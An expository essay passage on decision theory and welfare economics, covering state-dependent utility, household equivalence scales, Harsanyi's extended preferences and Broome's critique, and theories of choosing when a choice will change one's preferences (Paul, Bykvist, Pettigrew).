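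Among real bets, he is indifferent between $100 if she dies and a coin toss for $100 if she lives. If he gives her a probability p of living, the coin toss adds p × 1/2 × 20 = 10p to his expected utility and the bet on her death adds (1 − p) × 10. These are equal only if p = 1/2, which is what he really believes. If we had assumed that money was worth the same to him whether she lives or dies, we would have got p = 2/3.

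The method requires a husband's hypothetical rankings and real bets to agree on how he ranks prizes if his wife lives and if she dies. When they do, Baccelli explains, we can also find the beliefs of the cautious and ascetic husbands. We can discover that money would mean nothing to the devastated husband after his wife's death, and so avoid wrongly concluding that he is certain she will live. But we can't find the probability he assigns to her death, because no bet on it is worth anything to him.

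Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane use a closely related device, a hypothetical kind of act in which a separate experiment, such as drawing a ball from an urn, settles both the prize and the state of nature. For example, if the ball is red, Mr Smith's wife lives and he gets $100, and if it is black, she dies and he gets nothing. By ranking such acts, he reveals how much each prize is worth to him in each state, and we don't have to assume that any prize has a constant value.

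The difficulty with both methods is that Mr Smith's rankings could never show up in his choices. We could ask which of two lotteries he would choose if both gave his wife the same chance of survival and he believed that this was her chance. But the method also needs him to compare lotteries that give her different chances, including a lottery in which she certainly lives and one in which she certainly dies. He can only bet on the operation, so he never faces such a choice, whatever he believes about the outcome. Baccelli calls these choices impossible, although each option is possible on its own, unlike many of the options that Savage's reply required.

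A strict follower of revealed preference therefore can't use the method. In 2015 Baccelli concluded that any complete solution has to go beyond choices when the chooser can't influence the events. His later argument about maxmin expected utility provides an exception, but the conclusion still holds for people like Mr Smith, who follow the ordinary rule. On the mentalist view, the preferences themselves aren't odd. Mr Smith would certainly rather have his wife alive and no money than be a widower with $100, just as Darcy would rather Elizabeth accepted him. I find it harder to believe that he could say whether a 10 per cent chance is exactly right, when he has never had to weigh anything of the kind.

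### Jeffrey's preferences among propositions

Richard Jeffrey went further in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) and abandoned the division into acts, states of nature and consequences. In his theory a person ranks propositions, such as "I buy the racquet", "the picnic is by the sea" and "she lives and I have $100". Roughly, a person prefers whichever proposition they would be gladder to learn is true. We find a proposition's utility by averaging over the ways it could be true, as we did for Ana's move to the village.

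Jeffrey's theory does not need constant acts. The cook can rank "the egg is good and I have a six-egg omelette" without considering the same omelette with a rotten egg. The worth of money can depend on anything, because "I have $100" has a different utility when combined with "she lives" than with "she dies". Mr Smith can compare his wife's survival with her death even though he will never choose between them. Jeffrey's theory therefore starts from the kind of ranking that Karni and Schmeidler had to add to Savage's.

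Even so, a full ranking of propositions usually does not fix the probabilities. Suppose Mr Smith gives his wife an even chance of living, and her living has utility 1 and her dying utility −1, so the average is 0. We can multiply each proposition's probability by 1 + U/3, where U is its utility, and divide its utility by the same number. Her living then has probability 2/3 and utility 3/4, and her dying has probability 1/3 and utility −3/2. The average is still 0, since 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/3 × 3/2. As long as every proposition has a utility above −3, the new probabilities and utilities satisfy Jeffrey's averaging rule and keep all the propositions in the same order.

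We have less freedom here than in Savage's framework, where we could replace p by almost any q. Two propositions that Mr Smith finds equally welcome have the same U, so we multiply their probabilities by the same number, and his ranking determines how likely he thinks one is compared with the other. If there were no limit to how good or how bad things could be, his ranking would determine all his probabilities, because multiplying them in this way would make some of them negative. Otherwise we need another kind of evidence. The philosopher James Joyce, who developed Jeffrey's theory in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), adds the person's judgements about which of two propositions is more likely. Mrs Smith could get those by asking her husband what he thinks of her chances, but economists turned to bets to avoid relying on what people say.

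## Preferences over living another life with other tastes

Mr Smith's bets couldn't show how much a sum of money matters to him if his wife lives compared with if she dies. In 1979, the economists Robert Pollak and Terence Wales pointed out that a family's shopping similarly can't show how much extra money a couple needs once it has children. Other economists were then using surveys of household spending to estimate that amount.

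Pollak and Wales distinguished two kinds of preference, which Lind (2000) defines formally in *The Use of Household Welfare Functions to Estimate Equivalence Scales*. A household's conditional preferences rank baskets of goods given its size, so a family with two children might prefer one basket to another. Its unconditional preferences rank pairs of a basket and a family size, so the same family might prefer having two children and one basket to having no children and a different basket. Spending surveys reveal only conditional preferences. This is a problem for estimating equivalence scales, which are the ratios of the incomes at which two kinds of household are equally well off. Officials use these scales to set poverty lines for households of different sizes, and the scales are also relevant to alimony and life insurance.

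### The same shopping and opposite rankings

To prove this, let x be a basket of goods and z the number of children, and suppose that a utility function u(x, z) accounts for everything households buy. Take any function f(u, z) that rises with u for each fixed z. The number of children is already fixed when a household shops, so the affordable basket with the highest u also has the highest f(u, z). The household therefore buys the same things under either function, at any prices and income. But f can treat each family size differently, so it can move all the lives with children up or down in the ranking relative to the lives without them.

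For example, suppose that each child needs £100 of food a week. Measure money in hundreds of pounds, and let

u = (food − z) × (spending on other things) and v = u + 6z.

A household that maximises u sets aside £100 for each child's food and splits the rest of its money equally between food and other things. A household that maximises v does the same, because it can't change 6z by shopping.

| Household | Food | Other things | u | v |
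|---|---|---|---|---|
| No children, £800 | £400 | £400 | 16 | 16 |
| Two children, £1,000 | £600 | £400 | 16 | 28 |
| Two children, £800 | £500 | £300 | 9 | 21 |
| Two children, £600 | £400 | £200 | 4 | 16 |

According to u, a couple on £800 is better off without children, and with two children it would need £1,000 to be as well off as it was without them. According to v, the couple is better off with the children, and would still be as well off as a childless couple on £800 if its income fell to £600.

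Lind proves that for almost any equivalence scale, and any pattern of purchases that a utility function can explain, some utility function produces both. If we fix a scale at one set of prices, we can infer from purchases how it varies with prices. But as Browning, Chiappori and Lewbel (2006) note in *Estimating Consumption Economies of Scale, Adult Equivalence Scales, and Household Bargaining Power*, we can't infer its level from purchases.

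Deaton (1997), in *The Analysis of Household Surveys*, gives an example in which children have the same tastes as their parents but get a smaller share of everything. The size of the children's share matters a great deal to the welfare of both parents and children, but it doesn't change what the family buys.

Economists who publish equivalence scales have to add an assumption that purchases can't confirm. The oldest method, named after the nineteenth-century statistician Ernst Engel, assumes that two households are equally well off when they spend the same share of their budgets on food. Lind reports the objection that if a baby consumes little except food, a couple fully compensated for the cost of having one will spend a larger share on food than before, and Engel's method will wrongly count them as worse off. Deaton objects to what the method implies for adults who live together. Under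 this method, data from Pakistan in 1991 suggested that a couple needed only 1.52 times as much money as a single person to live as well. Deaton finds it incredible that each of them could therefore eat about a quarter less than a person living alone and be no worse off, in a country where food takes up more than half the budget.

Browning and colleagues prefer to ask instead how much money a woman living alone would need to buy goods she likes exactly as much as those she consumes as a wife. This compares her with herself, using only her own ranking of goods. They suggest using the answer, which they call an indifference scale, to decide how much life insurance a couple should buy. But they say explicitly that it doesn't cover a widow's grief or any change in her preferences after her husband's death, the effects that made Mr Smith's bets hard to interpret.

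### Whether having children fills the gap

Couples usually have some say in how many children they have, but much of the literature treats family size as outside their control. Lind argues that if a couple on £800 a week chooses to have two children, we can conclude that it prefers two children to any other number on that income. In the example, this preference rules out u and is consistent with v.

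We learn much less from the choice about how strong the preference is. With two children on £800, u is 9, and without them it is 16, so the couple's choice shows only that the children add more than 7. If they add 8, the couple would give up about £34 a week rather than be childless. If they add 12, as v implies, it would give up £200. To find out which is right, we would have to see the couple choose again at a different cost, but it can't undo the decision to have children.

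Family size is also not purely a matter of choice. Easterlin, Pollak and Wachter explain it by a couple's preferences for consumption, children and ways of controlling fertility, and by constraints such as their budget. A couple with three children may have wanted two but disliked contraception. Leroux, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2021), in *Childlessness, childfreeness and compensation*, study fair family policy for a society in which some people have children they didn't want and others want children they can't have. In their model, who counts as worst off depends on the number of children the policymaker takes as the reference point.

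Even a free choice might not give officials the comparison they want. Some economists argue that it makes no more sense to treat a chosen child as a cost to its parents than to treat a car as a loss to its buyer. Deaton agrees that, for this reason, the cost of a child can't be read directly from a household utility function. An official setting child benefit may want to count only the money and leave out the parents' joy. She then has to specify which costs and benefits she is counting, because the couple's decision doesn't separate them. The decision may also leave out the welfare of the child, who had no part in it.

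A couple decides whether to have children while it is still childless, so its choice reveals how childless people rank life with and without children. If parenthood changes tastes, parents might rank them differently. Economists often avoid this problem by assuming that preferences don't differ. Vil (2024), in *Children Costs in a One-adult Household*, estimates the cost of children to single parents in the United Kingdom on the assumption that parents' preferences don't vary with the make-up of the family. Ruiz-Castillo (1994), in *The Evolution of the Standard of Living in Spain, 1973-74 to 1980-81*, assumes a single unconditional utility function for all Spanish households because he has no theory for matching levels of satisfaction between households with different preferences.

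### One ranking for everybody

The economist John Harsanyi thought he had reason to believe that everyone shares such a ranking. He was trying to compare the well-being of different people without giving up ordinalism, the view that we can learn about people's well-being only from their preferences. Most ordinalists thought such comparisons were impossible, because each person's preferences show only what is better for that person.

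Harsanyi's solution was to have people rank whole situations, each of which includes the characteristics and tastes of the person in it. Such a ranking is called an extended preference. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) illustrates this with two people in a restaurant, Makena, who prefers meat, and Laurence, who prefers fish. Each can also have a preference between being Makena, with her tastes, and eating meat, and being Laurence, with his tastes, and eating fish. This preference compares one person's dinner with another's, and Ana needs the same kind of preference if moving would change her tastes.

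But Makena and Laurence might have different extended preferences, and then we wouldn't know whose to use. Harsanyi argued that this can't happen if we describe the situations fully enough. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People's preferences have causes, such as their genes and upbringing, and anyone subject to exactly the same causes would have the same preferences.
2. So if φ is a complete list of the causes, a single function U(L; φ) represents everyone's extended preferences over lives L, with no need to mention anyone's name.
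3. We can write all these causes into the descriptions of the lives.
4. Nothing is then left to make people's rankings differ, so everyone has the same extended preferences.

Kenneth Arrow reached the same conclusion by counting both wine and the ability to enjoy it among the goods a person receives. The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm proposed that whenever two people's preferences differ, we should find the cause and include it among the things they rank.

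### A cause is not an object

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, grants that there is a universal function but denies that it represents a universal ranking. He starts with a simple case. Suppose that someone's preferences between comfort c and excitement e depend on her age t:

U(c, e; t) = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

Comfort matters more to her as she gets older. Comfort and excitement are the objects of her preference, and age is a cause of it. If she has more comfort than excitement, U rises with t, but that doesn't mean she likes getting older. We can multiply U by 100/t to get

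V(c, e; t) = log c + (100/t − 1) log e.

At any given age, V ranks every combination of comfort and excitement just as U does. Yet V *falls* with age whenever e is greater than 1. Neither function shows whether she would like to be older. Pollak and Wales found the same freedom in household utility functions, where the number of children takes the place of age.

The mistake is easier to make when what causes her tastes is also one of the things she ranks. Suppose comfort is addictive, so the weight she gives it depends on how much she now has rather than on her age. When she has 60 units of comfort, she prefers a life with 60 of comfort and 40 of excitement to one with 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement, but when she has 40, she prefers the second life. Ana would be in the same position if she preferred whichever place she lived in, the city or the village.

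We might hope to settle the matter by judging each life by the tastes of the person living it, which means replacing t with c in both functions.

| Function, with c in place of t | 60 comfort, 40 excitement | 40 comfort, 60 excitement |
|---|---|---|
| U | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| V | 6.55 | 9.83 |

The two lives are equally good according to U, but the second is much better according to V. Since U and V represent the same preferences with the same causes, we have no reason to believe one rather than the other, and Broome concludes that we cannot tell from either how well off she is.

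Harsanyi's argument fails at its last step for the same reason. The causes of preference appear twice in U(L; φ), in L as features of a life that someone is contemplating and in φ as the influences that have shaped that person. Including them in L doesn't remove them from φ. So the function represents many rankings of lives, one for each set of causes, and provides no way to combine them. Kolm seems to have thought that people could escape the influence of their upbringing by treating it as one of the things they rank, which Broome calls "a fantasy".

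Greaves and Lederman illustrate this disagreement with an example from Broome. Olga values understanding more than money, and Neil values money more than understanding. Olga would rather be an academic than a banker. She would also rather be an academic with an academic's values and upbringing than a banker with a banker's values and upbringing. Neil has the opposite preference between these two lives. They will still disagree however much detail we add, because each judges the lives by the values he or she already has.

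This is a serious problem for the view that a full enough description gives Ana one permanent ordering. However full the description, she ranks the lives by her current tastes, and after some years in the village she might reverse that ranking.

### Whisky now and whisky later

Broome finds the same error in work on endogenous preferences, which are partly products of the choices we use them to judge. In 1978 the economist Menahem Yaari modelled addiction by letting the whisky a person has already drunk increase the amount of bread she would give up for more. In Broome's simplified version, she drinks w₁ of whisky in the first period, and in the second she ranks combinations of whisky w₂ and bread b₂ by

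U₂ = w₁w₂ + b₂.

Yaari assumed that a change is good for her if it raises her utility in one period and doesn't lower it in any other. Suppose that in the second period she has 3 units of whisky and 4 of bread. If she drank 1 unit in the first period, U₂ is 7, and if she drank 2, it is 10. The extra drinking seems to have done her later self some good. But we can divide U₂ by w₁ and represent the same preferences by

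w₂ + b₂/w₁.

This is 7 if she drank 1 unit in the first period and 5 if she drank 2, so now the extra drinking seems to have harmed her. In fact she may not care at all, in the second period, how much she drank in the first. The earlier whisky helped to cause her preferences, but it needn't be something she has preferences about. (Yaari avoided the mistake in a later paper.)

Elster's question about the Industrial Revolution has the same structure. If industry gave people a taste for industrial goods, a rise in one utility function doesn't show that industry made them better off, because an equally good function may have fallen.

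### If nothing of me were left

Broome separates Harsanyi's argument about causes from another that he finds mixed in with it. Suppose Olga took on all of Neil's characteristics. Nothing of Olga's personality would remain, so the life would be exactly as good for her as it is for Neil, and the same would be true of anyone else who took his place. So if one of two such lives is better for one person, it is better for everyone. If people prefer whatever would be better for them, they must all rank the lives the same way.

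Broome accepts everything except the assumption that people prefer what would be better for them. It can't be defended by saying that getting what she prefers is what makes a person better off, because a third person's preference for Neil's life over Olga's can't make Neil's life better for Neil than Olga's is for Olga. Preferences could instead be a guide to what is better, but that is plausible only if they are rational and well informed. Olga and Neil could both have rational, well-informed preferences and still disagree, since one values knowledge and the other luxury, and neither seems to be making a mistake. Broome is sure that some lives are better than others, but doubts that there is always a fact about which of two lives is better.

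In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) treats the failure of these arguments as a reason to reject ordinalism. He thinks people's well-being can be compared, so if preferences can't be the basis of the comparison, something else must be. A committed ordinalist could give up the comparisons instead, but that would be hard to accept, since nobody could then say that someone alive today is better off than a typical slave in ancient Rome.

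### What it means to prefer being someone else

So far we have assumed that Makena can have a preference about being Laurence. The legal scholar Matthew Adler questioned this in work that Greaves and Lederman discuss. If her preference is about a state of affairs in which she *is* Laurence, she knows that this state is impossible, and it is unclear how she could rank it. Adler therefore reinterpreted such preferences as judgements. On his account, when Makena "prefers" being herself with meat to being Laurence with fish, she judges that she would be better off with the meat than he would be with the fish.

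That makes sense of what people say, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to base well-being on preferences. If one life is better than another because people prefer it, and preferring it is just believing that it is better, then it is better because people believe it is. Greaves and Lederman remark that something may be cool because people believe it is, but that goodness surely doesn't work that way.

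They argue that extended preferences are ordinary preferences about one's own place in the world, and compare them to a kind of belief philosophers already recognise. The philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realises that the shopper is himself. He already knew that someone was making a mess, but now he learned which person in the scene he was. We can represent such a belief with a centred world, a pair (w, i) of a possible world w and a person i in that world. Makena's extended preferences then rank centred worlds. When we say that she prefers meat to fish, we mean that she ranks (she eats meat, Makena) above (she eats fish, Makena), so ordinary preferences are the special case in which the person stays the same.

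Makena can prefer being Laurence while knowing that she is Makena. Similarly, if she knew that she wouldn't recover from an illness, she couldn't coherently believe that she would, but she could coherently want to. Her preference for being Laurence, like Mr Smith's hypothetical rankings, can never show up directly in a choice, so only a mentalist can accept it.

### Greaves and Lederman's trilemma

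Greaves and Lederman still deny that extended preferences can be the basis for comparing people's well-being. They assume, as Broome argued, that people's extended preferences differ, and grant for the sake of argument that some sensible rule combines them into one ranking of who is better off. Two requirements on the rule look hard to give up. It should follow each person's preferences about their own life, so that Makena is better off with meat and Laurence with fish. And if everyone prefers one situation to another, it should rank the first as better.

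Now suppose that Makena and Laurence, the only two people involved, have these extended preferences:

- Makena: Laurence with meat ≻ Makena with meat ≻ Makena with fish ≻ Laurence with fish
- Laurence: Makena with fish ≻ Laurence with fish ≻ Laurence with meat ≻ Makena with meat

Each ordering is transitive, and each of them simply favours his or her own favourite dish whoever is eating it. Both prefer being Makena with fish to being Laurence with fish, and both prefer being Laurence with meat to being Makena with meat. Putting the two requirements together, we get a cycle:

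Makena with meat ≻ Makena with fish ≻ Laurence with fish ≻ Laurence with meat ≻ Makena with meat.

No ranking of well-being can look like that. The obvious solution is what Harsanyi called the principle of acceptance, under which everyone must defer to Makena's tastes when ranking situations in which they are Makena, and to Laurence's when ranking situations in which they are Laurence. The trilemma is about how to justify this principle.

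The principle is false if we require only that people be consistent and know the relevant facts. Olga may think so little of a banker's values that she would rather be a frustrated academic with those values than a satisfied banker with them. She has made no error of fact or logic. But then the rule for combining preferences must sometimes override what people want for their own lives, which defeats the purpose of basing well-being on preferences.

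We could also require that a fully informed person know which lives are better and never rank a worse life above a better one. The principle of acceptance then follows. But if Olga and Neil are both fully informed and still disagree, neither life can be better than the other, and the two lives can't be equally good either. The same holds for any two lives if even one informed person disagrees with the rest about them. In a country of millions, someone probably thinks education makes a life worse, so we couldn't say that a life with more education is better than an otherwise similar life with less, and we could make hardly any comparisons between people.

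Finally, we could insist that fully informed people always agree, because their preferences match the facts about well-being exactly. This restores the comparisons but doesn't explain where the facts come from. A life is better because informed people prefer it, but people count as informed only if they prefer the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because a rational person believes it, and then defining a rational person as someone who believes the truths of arithmetic. Robert's fully informed preferences would also depend on whether Sarah exists, even if he has no interest in her, because they would have to match hers.

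They call the last position consistent but unattractive, and suggest looking for another basis for comparison. One idea is to use an outcome's position in each person's ranking, so that two people are equally well off if each gets, say, their third-worst option. The result then depends on which options we list. If the restaurant adds a mushroom pie that Makena ranks below meat and Laurence ranks above fish, her meat moves up a place from the bottom and his fish doesn't, though neither dinner has changed. Another idea is that one person's desire can simply be stronger than another's, as when we say that one child wants an ice cream more than another does. Greaves and Lederman think this idea deserves more attention than it has had, but nobody has worked out how to measure this strength.

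For most of their argument, they assume that each person's preferences stay fixed, because they know of no good account of lifetime well-being for someone whose fundamental preferences change. They mention that we could include such people by treating Ana before the move and Ana after it as two centres, much like Makena and Laurence. If extended preferences let us compare different people, they would also let us compare Ana at different times and add up how well her life goes across the change. But the trilemma applies to these two Anas as well. Each can rank all the lives open to her, including those with the other's tastes, and if they disagree, we have no neutral ranking to settle the disagreement.

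## Choosing when the choice will change what one wants

Ana has to decide whether to live in the village even if living there would change how she ranks the two lives. Philosophers disagree about which preferences she should go by, and the rules they propose handle some kinds of change better than others.

### Glad either way, or sorry either way

In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) describes a philosopher who could teach in Oxford or move to Sweden and play the fiddle for a living. Whichever life she chooses, she will come to prefer it to the other. Bykvist contrasts her with an unmarried man who will regret either choice. If he marries, he will form such high ideals of marriage that his own marriage falls short, and he will wish he were single. If he stays single, his standards will stay modest, and he will wish he had married.

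Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes a writer with the same problem. Cheragh has been planning a novel for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would think the book a waste of effort. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and know that the book would have met them.

None of these people can decide by asking whether they will be glad afterwards, because the philosopher will be glad whatever she does and the other two will be sorry whatever they do. Defining the better life as the one a person prefers once she has chosen doesn't help. Whichever of Oxford and Sweden the philosopher goes to would then be better for her, so she would have to know what she was going to do before she could work out what to do.

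Bykvist represents such cases with numbers, which are positive if the person favours a life, negative if she dislikes it and zero if she is indifferent. With one choice of numbers, his two cases look like this:

| Person | Rating of the life they lead | Rating of the other life |
|---|---|---|
| Philosopher in Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| Fiddler in Sweden | 8 | 6 |
| Married man | −2 | 0 |
| Single man | 6 | 8 |

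### What a childless person can know about parenthood

Much of the recent debate began with the philosopher L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014), which distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches her what something is like and she couldn't have learned this any other way. *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell 2023) gives the example of tasting a durian, a fruit with a unique flavour. An experience is personally transformative if it changes something central to who she is, such as her values. A divorce or a course of therapy might do this, but tasting a durian is unlikely to. Some experiences can be transformative in both ways, such as having a first child, Paul's main example, or falling in love for the first time, the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative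 Experience*.

Paul argues that a childless person can't choose parenthood rationally by the standards of decision theory if she bases the choice on what parenthood will be like for her. To calculate an expected utility, she has to assign a utility to being a parent, which requires imagining that life in a way she can't before having a child. Paul thinks statistics about other parents are too coarse to predict how she will experience it.

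Critics have answered this argument in several ways. According to Strohmaier and Messerli, a review of studies by Mathony and Messerli found that people predict their future happiness no less accurately for transformative experiences than for others. Pettigrew would treat the unknown utility like any other uncertainty. If a woman is deciding whether to have a child, and 40 per cent of parents who were once much like her give parenthood a utility of 2 while 60 per cent give it 4, she can use the average of 3.2.

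Reuter and Messerli (2018) point out that the unknown experience may not matter enough to affect the decision. Suppose a woman gives 40 per cent of the weight to whether her partner wants a child, 35 per cent to money and 25 per cent to what parenthood will feel like. Her partner is fully in favour, and money favours neither option, so each gets half the weight for money. Having a child then scores at least 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575. Not having one scores at most 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425, which it reaches only if the experience of parenthood counts entirely against having a child.

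Paul's own solution is for a woman to ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become, instead of predicting how she will like it. Strohmaier and Messerli find a tension between this solution and Paul's view that people choose authentically only if they imagine themselves in the futures they are choosing between. Someone who chooses for the sake of discovery hasn't done that.

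These replies mostly concern what people can know. A woman who knew exactly how she would feel as a parent might still find that her present values favoured one life and her later values the other.

### Going by present preferences

Ana could go by what she wants now. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs takes this view, and Strohmaier and Messerli suggest some ways to support it. If choosing rationally means taking effective means to one's ends, it makes little sense to serve ends one has given up or doesn't yet have. A person's present preferences may also already reflect her later ones. A man who realises he will want to go fishing when he retires may start to save for it, because he cares now about how he will feel then. If he also counted his future wish separately, he would count it twice.

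The rule is also easier to apply, because Ana's present ranking covers both lives and she doesn't have to compare how strongly she feels now with how strongly she would feel later.

But people don't always care about their future selves in this way. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine that the man values hard work and resents the idler he expects to become, so he saves less to make sure he never goes fishing. Isaacs accepts this kind of result when a person's present and future aims are directly opposed. That result is harder to accept if the retired man has to live with the decision for thirty years. Means-end reasoning may explain why he can't act on ends he doesn't share, but it doesn't show that he is right to ignore his future self, who will bear the consequences.

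### Going by the preferences of the life one leads

Bykvist proposes that one life is better for someone than another if she would favour the first, while living it, more than she would favour the second while living that one. In the table, this means comparing only the ratings in the middle column. The fiddler's life (8) is better than the Oxford philosopher's (0), and staying single (6) is better than marrying (−2), even though the single man will wish he had married. *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist 2006) applies the same idea to what people ought to do for their own good, ignoring how a person leading one life would feel about the lives she isn't leading.

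Suppose Ana now rates life in the city 10 and life in the village 4, but would rate life in the village 9 once she had settled there. If she stays in the city, her tastes won't change. Under Bykvist's rule she should stay, by 10 to 9.

The rule conflicts with a seemingly obvious principle that Bykvist calls Dominance, on which life A is better for a person than life B if she would prefer A whichever of the two she led. He rejects Dominance because of cases like that of a person who would rate A at 0 and B at −2 if she lived A, but A at 8 and B at 6 if she lived B. She would prefer A in either life, but she would be indifferent to A if she lived it and happy with B if she lived that instead.

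Dominance can also lead in a circle. Suppose that Ana's ranking of three places depends on where she lives:

- in the city: seaside ≻ city ≻ village
- in the village: city ≻ village ≻ seaside
- at the seaside: village ≻ seaside ≻ city

Each ranking is transitive. But she prefers the city to the village whether she lives in the city or the village, so by Dominance the city is better for her than the village. By the same reasoning, the village is better than the seaside, and the seaside is better than the city.

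Ideals cause more difficulty for Bykvist's rule. As he points out, someone who wants to be honest in ten years wants this whether or not she will still care about honesty then. If she could become a contented liar, the rule would count the liar's contentment in full and ignore her present horror. Bykvist partly answers this by allowing that the rule may apply only to lives that are equally desirable in themselves. That would exclude the liar's life if honesty is objectively better. But Ana and her later self may disagree about which lives are desirable in themselves.

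### Looking for a value that stays the same

Some apparent changes of preference leave a person's underlying values unchanged. In an example from Pettigrew, a friend offers on Monday to bring him a tub of ice cream on Friday. Pettigrew prefers lemon sorbet early in the week and dark chocolate at the end of it. He should obviously ask for chocolate, and he doesn't have to choose between two sets of values, because he values the same thing all week, the pleasure of eating. Pettigrew's brother once joked that he didn't want to learn to like broccoli, because then he would eat it, and he hates it. The joke works because he hates only the taste, which he would no longer hate if he learned to like it.

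The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that we can explain even addiction and the effects of advertising without supposing that people's basic tastes change. On this view, Ana might want enjoyment wherever she lives, and get it from concerts in the city and from quiet in the village.

The constant value is harder to find when people's ideals change. Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who is choosing between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She now values conformity slightly more than directing her own work, and police training would make her value conformity far more. One could say that she always values getting whatever she endorses at the time. We could then assess how far she gets what she endorses at each moment of a career and add up the results.

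Pettigrew has two objections to this. The first is that the sum can count against working towards something one values, which is surely reasonable to do. Chinara would badly want to have finished a novel while she was writing it, but would stop caring as soon as it was done. She would never have what she wanted at the time she wanted it, so the sum would count against writing the novel. The second objection is that the sum makes it too easy to abandon one's values. If the police force would satisfy Aneri's new values slightly better than conservation satisfies her present ones, the sum would favour joining, however alien the new values seem to her now. Bykvist's rule has the same consequence, since it also ignores how much a person's values would change.

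A more ambitious version of the idea is that there is one correct set of values and people change their minds about what it is. Many new parents talk as if this were true, saying that holding the baby taught them how much family matters. If it is true, Ana's choice raises no new problem. Someone who is certain that tomorrow she will be 70 per cent confident of rain should be 70 per cent confident now, and if Ana expects to learn that village life is better, she should already think so. But this reasoning works only if her later self would know more about what is valuable. She may think that the village would dull her judgement, or that nothing makes concerts objectively better or worse than quiet. Pettigrew rejects the view because it requires an implausibly strong belief in objective value.

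### Preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about their own preferences. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example is an addict who wants a drug but would prefer not to want it. Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed in 2006 that people should use these higher-order preferences to make big decisions that would change what they want. Ana would ask whether she would rather be someone who loves concerts or someone who loves quiet.

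The proposal works well for Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters. Giang values only serious things but wishes he valued frivolity a little more, and he expects that spending time with his friend Gail would change him in this way. If he has no conflicting wishes, he should see more of Gail.

But higher-order preferences can change along with the others. A childless woman may be glad that she doesn't want children, and after having one she may be glad that she does. We could ask which of those attitudes she would prefer to have, but that preference may change too, and few people have preferences of a much higher order. For example, a man might wish he preferred Handel to reality television, also wish he weren't such a snob, and have no further opinion.

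Pettigrew also doubts that higher-order preferences should override ordinary ones when the two conflict. If someone believes that it is colder than 15 degrees but denies that it is colder than 30, she has to give up one of these views, but consistency alone doesn't determine which. Similarly, someone who loves city life but wishes she preferred the country could learn to love the country or stop wishing. One possible defence of giving higher-order preferences priority is that people do better when they satisfy the preferences they approve of having. Strohmaier and Messerli are sceptical, because studies find that people's satisfaction with life falls on average after they become parents and stays below its earlier level for several years. A woman might want to want a child, act on that wish and be less happy as a result.

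### Averaging Ana's selves

Pettigrew's aggregate utility solution gives a say to more than one self. He thinks of a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves, and of the present self as deciding for all of them. To find the utility of a possible life, we average the utilities that the selves in that life give to it:

U(life) = w₁u₁(life) + w₂u₂(life) + …,

where each u is one self's utility, each w is the weight that the present self gives to that self, and the weights add up to 1. Ana then compares the lives using these averages. The probabilities she uses are her present ones, since she should already have taken account of what she used to believe and what she expects to learn.

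We can leave out Ana's past and give her later self the weight w, so that her present self has the weight 1 − w. If she stays in the city, both selves give her life 10, so the average is 10 whatever the weights. If she moves, the average is

4(1 − w) + 9w = 4 + 5w.

This can't exceed 9, so the city ranks higher whatever the weights. The village self's opinion of the city doesn't matter, because nobody with her tastes exists if Ana stays.

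But the unit of the village self's scale is arbitrary. If we double her numbers, the village gets 18 from her instead of 9. The average for the village is now

4(1 − w) + 18w = 4 + 14w,

which is greater than 10 if w is greater than 3/7. Ana should therefore move if she gives her two selves equal weight, although nothing has changed except the way we write down her later preferences. The zero matters as well. If we add 5 to each of the village self's original numbers instead of doubling them, the village wins when w is greater than 3/5.

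Bykvist's rule has the same weakness. It gives the same verdict as Pettigrew's does when the later self has all the weight, and doubling her scale changes the result from 10 against 9 to 10 against 18. Bykvist notes that his rule needs no common scale when a person would favour one life and dislike the other, but Ana would favour both, so the rule needs one in her case.

### Putting two selves on one scale

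Pettigrew first measures each self's utilities separately, using the gambles that self would accept. To connect the scales, his Matching Intervals Solution is to find a gap between two outcomes that matters as much to one self as some other gap matters to another self. Suppose that missing a season of concerts matters to Ana now exactly as much as a winter without heating would matter to her in the village. If the first gap is 3 points on her present scale and the second is 1.5 points on the village scale, we should double the village numbers.

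That fixes the unit but not the zero. To fix the zero, Bykvist suggests measuring how much a person favours something by how much she prefers it to something she is indifferent towards. Each self's neutral point then counts as zero.

We still have to know which gaps match. Pettigrew thinks this is easier for the selves of one person than for different people, because a later self has far more insight into her earlier selves than into the minds of even her close friends. Strohmaier and Messerli reply, citing Arif Ahmed, that memory is a poor guide. Mothers remember that childbirth hurt but often can't recall how the pain felt, and people also misremember how much they valued past experiences. Also, the self who could remember both lives exists only if Ana moves, so while she is deciding she has to guess what that self would say.

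Isaacs has a more basic objection to averaging utilities. Preferences between gambles don't put different people's utilities on a common scale, so averaging them assumes a richer notion of utility than decision theory normally provides. Isaacs was criticising the use of other parents' utilities to predict one's own, but the argument applies equally to two versions of Ana.

Randell argues that, even for a single self, gambles mismeasure the value of an experience when risk is part of what makes it worth having. To measure how much a mountaineer values reaching the top of Everest, we would ask which gamble she would exchange for a guarantee of getting there. But the ascent she values is one that could fail. Describing the outcome as "reaching the top after a dangerous climb" doesn't help, because the guarantee still removes the danger. Randell thinks many life-changing choices are similar.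 A new teacher risks becoming as jaded as her colleagues, and part of the value of the job may lie in facing that risk and staying committed. The argument is less convincing for parenthood, where, as Randell accepts, danger to the child only makes things worse.

### Choosing the weights

Even with a common scale, Ana would need to know how much weight to give her later self. Pettigrew thinks rationality leaves this largely open, but that some weights are more reasonable than others. She may owe something to a past self whose sacrifices she now benefits from, and she may give less weight to a future self who shares few of her memories or values. In later work, he adds that she may ignore a self whose values she finds morally abhorrent.

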